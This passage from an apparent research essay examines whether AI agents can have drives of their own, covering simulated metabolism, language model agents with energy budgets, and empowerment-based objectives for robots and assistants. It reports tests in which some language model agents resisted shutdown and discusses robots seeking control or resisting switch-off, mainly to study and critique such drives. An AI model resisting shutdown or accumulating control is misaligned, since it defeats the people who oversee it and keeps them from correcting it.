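Agents like these can be adaptive, since they respond to danger before it kills them. It is less clear whether they have anything to lose. In the grid world, the agent dies at a certain level of thirst because the program contains a rule that ends its life there. If a programmer deleted that rule, the agent could carry on with its water level at −50, because the simulated water does nothing to keep it running. An animal can't be saved from dehydration this way, because its cells need water to work.

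*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes a broader objection. An organism's metabolism maintains the organism itself, whereas a data centre's electricity powers a calculation. On this view, an AI model is a pattern imposed on silicon that does not depend on that pattern, so the data centre's energy use is not the model's metabolism. The argument relies partly on idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and treats metabolism as the outward appearance of a subject. But one can reject idealism and still distinguish between a system that maintains itself and one whose hardware is maintained for it. A data centre's operators pay for its power and replace its broken parts, whatever the model does.

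The best reply is that a more detailed simulation would have no single rule to delete. Suppose a program simulates thousands of molecules, some of which form a membrane that holds the others together. Reactions among the others replace molecules that the membrane loses. If the reactions stop, the simulated cell falls apart, although the programmer wrote no rule that it must die. Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description", and this cell does so at the level of the simulated chemistry. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that Froese and Ziemke's own examples are largely simulations of biochemical processes.

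A critic can object that the computer would keep running whether or not the simulated cell survived, and that someone could restore the cell from a saved copy. The first objection is weak because the physical world also continues when a real cell dies. The second shows only that someone could undo the loss. Even if scientists could rebuild a dead bacterium molecule by molecule, bacteria would still have to maintain themselves to stay alive.

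A simulated cell of this kind therefore meets the condition as Froese and Ziemke wrote it, but an energy variable alone does not. Someone who wants to exclude the simulated cell has to also require that the self-production be physical, and explain why physical matter is necessary for having goals.

### Language model agents

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model, which predicts text, and lets the model's output call tools such as a web browser. In its usual form, the agent lacks constitutive autonomy because the model's weights, the numbers set in training, remain in storage whether or not the model is running, and people provide the computers and electricity.

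An agent that had to earn money to rent its own servers would be more precarious, because it would stop running if it stopped earning. If it copied itself to new servers as old ones failed, it would also produce its own continuation. It could show adaptivity by looking for work before its money ran out. Such an agent would be a much stronger candidate than a model with an energy counter, although it would still depend on people to make the servers.

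Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that current language model agents lack motives of their own. They say these agents work only on external inputs, do not keep learning from experience, and cannot refuse to produce an output. Rewards for curiosity would give the agents only an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation. Genuine intrinsic motivation, in their view, involves finding a task interesting or changing it to make it more enjoyable. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute these gaps to a lack of consciousness.

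The model's lack of continued learning matters more for intrinsic motivation than the fact that it must always produce some output. An agent that must produce output can still write that it refuses to do a task, and a person cannot decide to stop having thoughts either. But in ordinary use, the model's weights are fixed and the program calculates no reward, so nothing makes the model lose interest in a task once it has mastered it. Training could still have left it with a standing tendency to seek information or control. We could find out by studying its behaviour and internal workings, without first deciding whether it is conscious.

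Li (2026) takes a more optimistic view in *Metabolic Self-Organization*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Li gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a limited energy budget and deducted energy for every token, or piece of text, it produced. The model lasted more than 31 steps when its input included information about its energy, compared with about 20 without it. When Li took this information away, the model collapsed within 13 steps. Li concludes that vulnerability can bring about agency in such a system.

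The experiment shows that feedback about a budget can change how long the model lasts, but not that the model cares about lasting. A language model is trained on many texts in which tired or hungry characters do less, so it might write less when its input mentions low energy. One could test this by giving the same number a neutral label, such as "column C", and letting the model discover what happens at zero. The budget is also a simulated need of the simplest kind, because running out doesn't harm the model's weights.

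In tests, some language model agents have acted to stop people from switching them off. The agents may have a drive to keep running, may be trying to finish a task, or may be imitating the many stories in which machines resist their makers. Each explanation predicts different behavior when the experimenter changes the situation.

If the agent resists shutdown to finish its task, it should stop resisting when it knows that another program will finish the task equally well. If it is imitating stories from its training data, its behaviour should depend on the wording. It might resist when an engineer threatens to "kill" it but do nothing when a maintenance schedule implies the same outcome in technical language. Researchers could also train a model without such stories and see whether it still resists.

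A drive for self-preservation should persist through all these changes. The agent should protect itself even when it has no task, give up some success at other tasks to do so, and give up more when the danger is greater. Even then, researchers would need to find out what it was protecting, because the current conversation, the running program and the stored weights can each end without the others ending.

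An imitation could also become a drive. If a model learned from stories to protect itself but now did so consistently, even when it had to give up something else to do so, it would have the drive wherever the drive came from. But the model would still lack constitutive autonomy, because its weights would remain in storage whether or not it stayed switched on.

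## What these drives mean for people and other agents

A robot's drives affect the people around it whether or not its goals count as its own. A drive for control affects them most directly, because people can increase or reduce that control.

### Control for its own sake

Suppose a robot earns reward for its own empowerment and can reach four rooms, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. A key to four more rooms would raise this to 3 bits, so the robot has a reason to take the key even if it needs nothing from those rooms. Agents in Crafter gathered wood and saplings without being given a task for much the same reason. The robot also has a reason to stop people from taking the key back, just as it has a reason to stop them from switching it off.

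People can reduce the robot's control by being unpredictable. Someone who keeps bumping into the robot, so that it often ends up in the wrong place, reduces its empowerment just as the slippery floor did. The robot would gain empowerment by shutting her out of the room, even though she isn't interfering with any task.

An agent that seeks control only as a means to another goal, as in instrumental convergence, has a more limited reason to seek it. The robot that fetches coffee would take the key only if the coffee were behind a locked door, and it would have no use for the key afterwards. For a robot with a drive for control, more control is always worth having. Each doubling of the outcomes it can reach adds 1 bit of empowerment, so every extra room within its horizon adds some value, though less than the last.

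*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes how a robot might protect itself without having a drive for control. If its fixed aim were people's well-being, it might learn to protect itself because it has to exist to prevent harm. It would do so only as long as this harmed nobody.

### When several agents seek control

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents that seek empowerment to come to care for one another. Other agents can expand or limit an agent's future options, so protecting reliable partners benefits it over a long life. An agent might even treat such a partner as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict others when one agent's gain is another's loss, but they think this will often backfire in an open-ended world.

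The simulations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* show cases in which it doesn't. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise. If it controls a single quantity, such as an angle, its empowerment is

𝓔 = ½ log₂[1 + S/(N + I)]

where S is the variance its own actions can produce, N is the noise in its sensor and I is the variance that other agents add. With S = 15 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If a neighbour adds I = 4, it has only 1 bit. The program adjusts each agent's range of actions in turn until none could gain by changing its own, which is a Nash equilibrium.

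In the first simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent controlled one pendulum through a motor at its hinge. When one motor was much stronger, the agent with that motor usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker agent back. When the motors were similar in strength, both agents could get upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than in the states where one agent dominated.

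This result weakens the hope that powerful machines will come to care about weaker people because doing so benefits the machines. But it does not fully test Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, since the pendulums looked only 1.3 seconds ahead and could not die. The larger problem is that an agent that cares for a partner as a means to its own control may stop caring when the partner is no longer useful.

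The second simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without a drive for empowerment, the agents soon all moved in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent sought its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

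A drive for control does not always divide a group. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents with a similar aim, keeping as many different future views open as possible, flocked together in the same direction. The pendulum and flock agents measured control only over their own angle or heading. A group's behavior therefore depends heavily on which outcomes its members try to control.

The researchers also gave some agents the aim of increasing another agent's empowerment. A pendulum whose motor was too weak to get it upright alone could do so with such a helper. In a flock of 100, one agent was the "leader" and the rest aimed to increase its empowerment. They lined up with one another, and the leader moved against them. This raised the leader's empowerment, but the others had to give up their own freedom of direction.

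### Rewarding a machine for a person's control

A machine that helps someone usually has to work out what she wants, and it may guess wrong. An alternative is to reward it for her empowerment, so that it makes her more able to get whatever she wants. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed this as a way to achieve much of what the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wanted from his laws, under which robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Their version couples three kinds of empowerment:

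| Whose actions | Whose future they influence | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | The person's | The robot protects her |
| The person's | The robot's | The robot responds to her |
| The robot's | The robot's | The robot preserves itself |

A designer could, for example, have the robot maximise a weighted sum of the three. An injured or imprisoned person can do less, so the robot has a reason to prevent injury and imprisonment, and it does not need to understand language to do so. Salge and Polani demonstrated the idea only in proof-of-principle scenarios.

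The second row is important. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier design for companions in computer games instead included the companion's influence over the player. A household robot with that term would earn reward for having power over its owner. The third row also needs a small weight, because it brings back the robot's reason to resist being switched off.

Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant had:

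R = R_original + c · 𝓔_human

where c sets how much her control counts. They first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where she wanted to go. They compared it with assistants that inferred her goal from her movements. The table shows how often she reached the goal over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

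| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Inferring the person's goal was faster when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem because it didn't try to infer the person's goal.

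In the second test, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override their controls but didn't know where the flags were. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so Du and colleagues based the copilot's bonus on a substitute, how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this bonus and 17% without it. They also rated the copilot higher for making parts of the game easier when it had the bonus (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

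Both copilots also earned reward for successful landings, so the study shows that empowerment can improve a task reward, not that it can replace one. When the weight c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft that has landed has few places left to go, so a copilot that gives too much weight to the player's options will stop her from landing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

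𝓔(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼 Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s₊ | sₜ)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s₊ is the state at a random later time. The program learns how much more likely a later state becomes given the human's action, so it doesn't have to model the person's goals or simulate everything they might do. Myers and colleagues report that this method did better than earlier ones in simple test worlds and worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

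They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that she acts more or less rationally, that every state can be reached, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is strong, because most people are more likely to want to be in the kitchen than in the broom cupboard. A guarantee about the average goal therefore gives little assurance about any particular person's goal.

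An assistant rewarded for a person's effective empowerment could also score higher by leading her to places where she hesitates than to places where she knows what she wants. If she always turns left at a fork, she has no effective empowerment there, like the earlier agent that always goes left, but if she is so undecided that she is equally likely to turn either way, she has 1 bit.

### The person who is not being helped

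Most assistants share their surroundings with people they don't serve. If a manager's scheduling program reserves all the best meeting rooms, her colleagues will find it harder to organise their own work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The assistant earns reward only for helping the user.

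They measure the bystander's loss as

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The reference is an assistant that acts at random. A positive D_B means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Measuring a person's empowerment, or how much their actions can affect their future state, can detect a loss of control that we would miss if we looked only at where they end up. Suppose a robot pushes a patient's wheelchair to every room in a hospital but ignores where she asks to go. Her actions no longer affect which room she is in.

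Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
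| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander as a source of noise and freezes her to remove it. When the other assistant calculates the user's empowerment, it already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to stop her. More ability did not always mean more harm, because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking someone else.

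The assistants caused harm in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the reference. Here the reference is an assistant that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees her by accident, so an assistant that ignores her counts as disempowering her. If the reference were no assistant, she would have lost nothing. The layouts were also atypical, because the program that generated them always started the user somewhere boxes could trap her. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the assistant's objective matters than of how often real assistants would harm bystanders.

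One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In another 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached her goals. Someone has to decide how much each person's control should count, because the formula doesn't determine this. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

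### Serving what people want and changing it

A system can reduce a person's control by doing what she asks, even when she is the only person involved. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this is likely, because a system that tries to satisfy people's intentions can also influence those intentions.

Suppose a music program earns reward whenever it plays something its listener wants to hear. While her tastes are varied, it chooses correctly 70% of the time. If it gradually gets her used to one kind of song, it can choose correctly nearly every time. She then gets what she wants more often, but her tastes have narrowed. This can happen without the program seeking power or deceiving her, and she may feel as much in control as before.

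Mitelut and colleagues support the argument with simulations of simple learning agents that recommend actions to people. In these simulations, small random biases could grow over repeated interactions, and people's values could change drastically even when the AI influenced them only a tenth or a hundredth as much as other things did. The researchers propose that AI systems should predict how their actions will affect people's future agency, and that designers should penalise any loss of agency separately from the reward for satisfying people. They also suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values.

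The simulations show that such a drift is possible, but not how common it is. The music program has an incentive to narrow the listener's taste only if its training also rewards it for her later satisfaction. A designer could remove this incentive by rewarding the program only for satisfying the listener's original preferences, but it would then keep playing the same kind of music even after her taste changed.

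Influence also doesn't always reduce a person's agency. A good piano teacher changes what her pupil wants to play, and he ends up able to play more. Predicting someone's choices doesn't seem to take away their agency either, though Mitelut and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could do so. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order coffee, but the customer can still order tea.

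### Options that nobody wants

One objection to all these proposals is that options are worth little to people who don't want them. Someone who likes three television channels gains almost nothing from another thousand. An option can even be harmful. A man trying to stop smoking may ask his wife to hide his cigarettes, and an assistant that maximised his empowerment would have a reason to find them for him.

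Potential empowerment counts too many options. Effective empowerment partly corrects this, because channels a viewer never watches add nothing to it. But it also leaves out options that people value, such as a fire exit that nobody has ever used or an employee's ability to leave a job she likes. These options matter to people because their circumstances or their minds may change.

The reply is much stronger against maximising someone's options than against protecting the ones she has. An assistant that must not lock a fire exit without permission does not need to calculate how valuable the exit is. It can also let a player land her spacecraft or a smoker quit, because they have chosen to give up those options themselves.

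### Whether to give machines such drives

The case for intrinsic drives is most plausible for robots that have to learn things their designers did not foresee, such as how to handle unfamiliar objects and requests in a hospital or private home. Rewards for novelty, surprise or growing competence can lead these robots to acquire useful skills. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) ask how people could introduce such robots responsibly.

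They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible because people disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to include, the values change over time, and engineers may be unable to build every exception to them into a machine. They think the remaining misalignment can be acceptable only if the risk is limited, those who impose it can justify it given who bears it, and people can revise their judgement later.

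In practice, van Lier and colleagues would introduce a robot in four stages:

1. Developers test what the robot can do, and make sure its appearance doesn't suggest abilities that it lacks.
2. Experts decide which settings suit it, and may decide that it should not be used at all.
3. An organisation such as a hospital or museum tries it out gradually, and sets limits on what it may learn.
4. Only then may people use it at home, within those limits.

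They compare this to living with animals. We can't predict exactly what a dog will do, but we know roughly what dogs can do, and we can keep a dangerous one away from children.

The plan is sensible, but its second stage requires experts to judge how likely and how serious each possible failure is. Van Lier and colleagues themselves object to relying on imagined scenarios because nobody knows how probable they are. A gradual introduction helps only if the early failures are small and resemble the later ones. Unlike dogs, robots can also receive software updates, so if thousands of them shared what they had learned, they could all acquire the same bad habit overnight.

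The robots described in the paper seek novelty, surprise or competence, so its defence does not cover every drive discussed here. Van Lier and colleagues explicitly exclude machines that choose their own final goals. Their safeguards require that people can still intervene and shut the robot down. A drive for survival or for the robot's own control would give it a reason to undermine those safeguards.

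Drives to learn carry risks too. A robot rewarded for learning how people behave might hide an old man's glasses to see what he does. Once it could predict his reaction, it would have no further reason to hide them, but a robot that sought control over him would still have one.

There is also a strong case for leaving such drives out altogether. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge that most robots are built for a specific purpose and have little need for open-ended learning. Where exploration is useful, engineers can often reward it in a simulator and remove the reward before the robot is used around people. Removing the reward would not undo habits the robot had already learned, and the robot would adapt less well to a new home. For a machine that cleans floors or delivers medicine, these drawbacks are usually acceptable.

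A drive for the machine's own survival or control is harder to justify than a drive to learn. Christov-Moore and colleagues want robots that can look after themselves in places such as disaster zones, where nobody can repair them. But a rescue robot can recharge its battery and avoid falling masonry without a drive to survive, because it has to do both to rescue people. A designer can tell it to stop once those people are safe.
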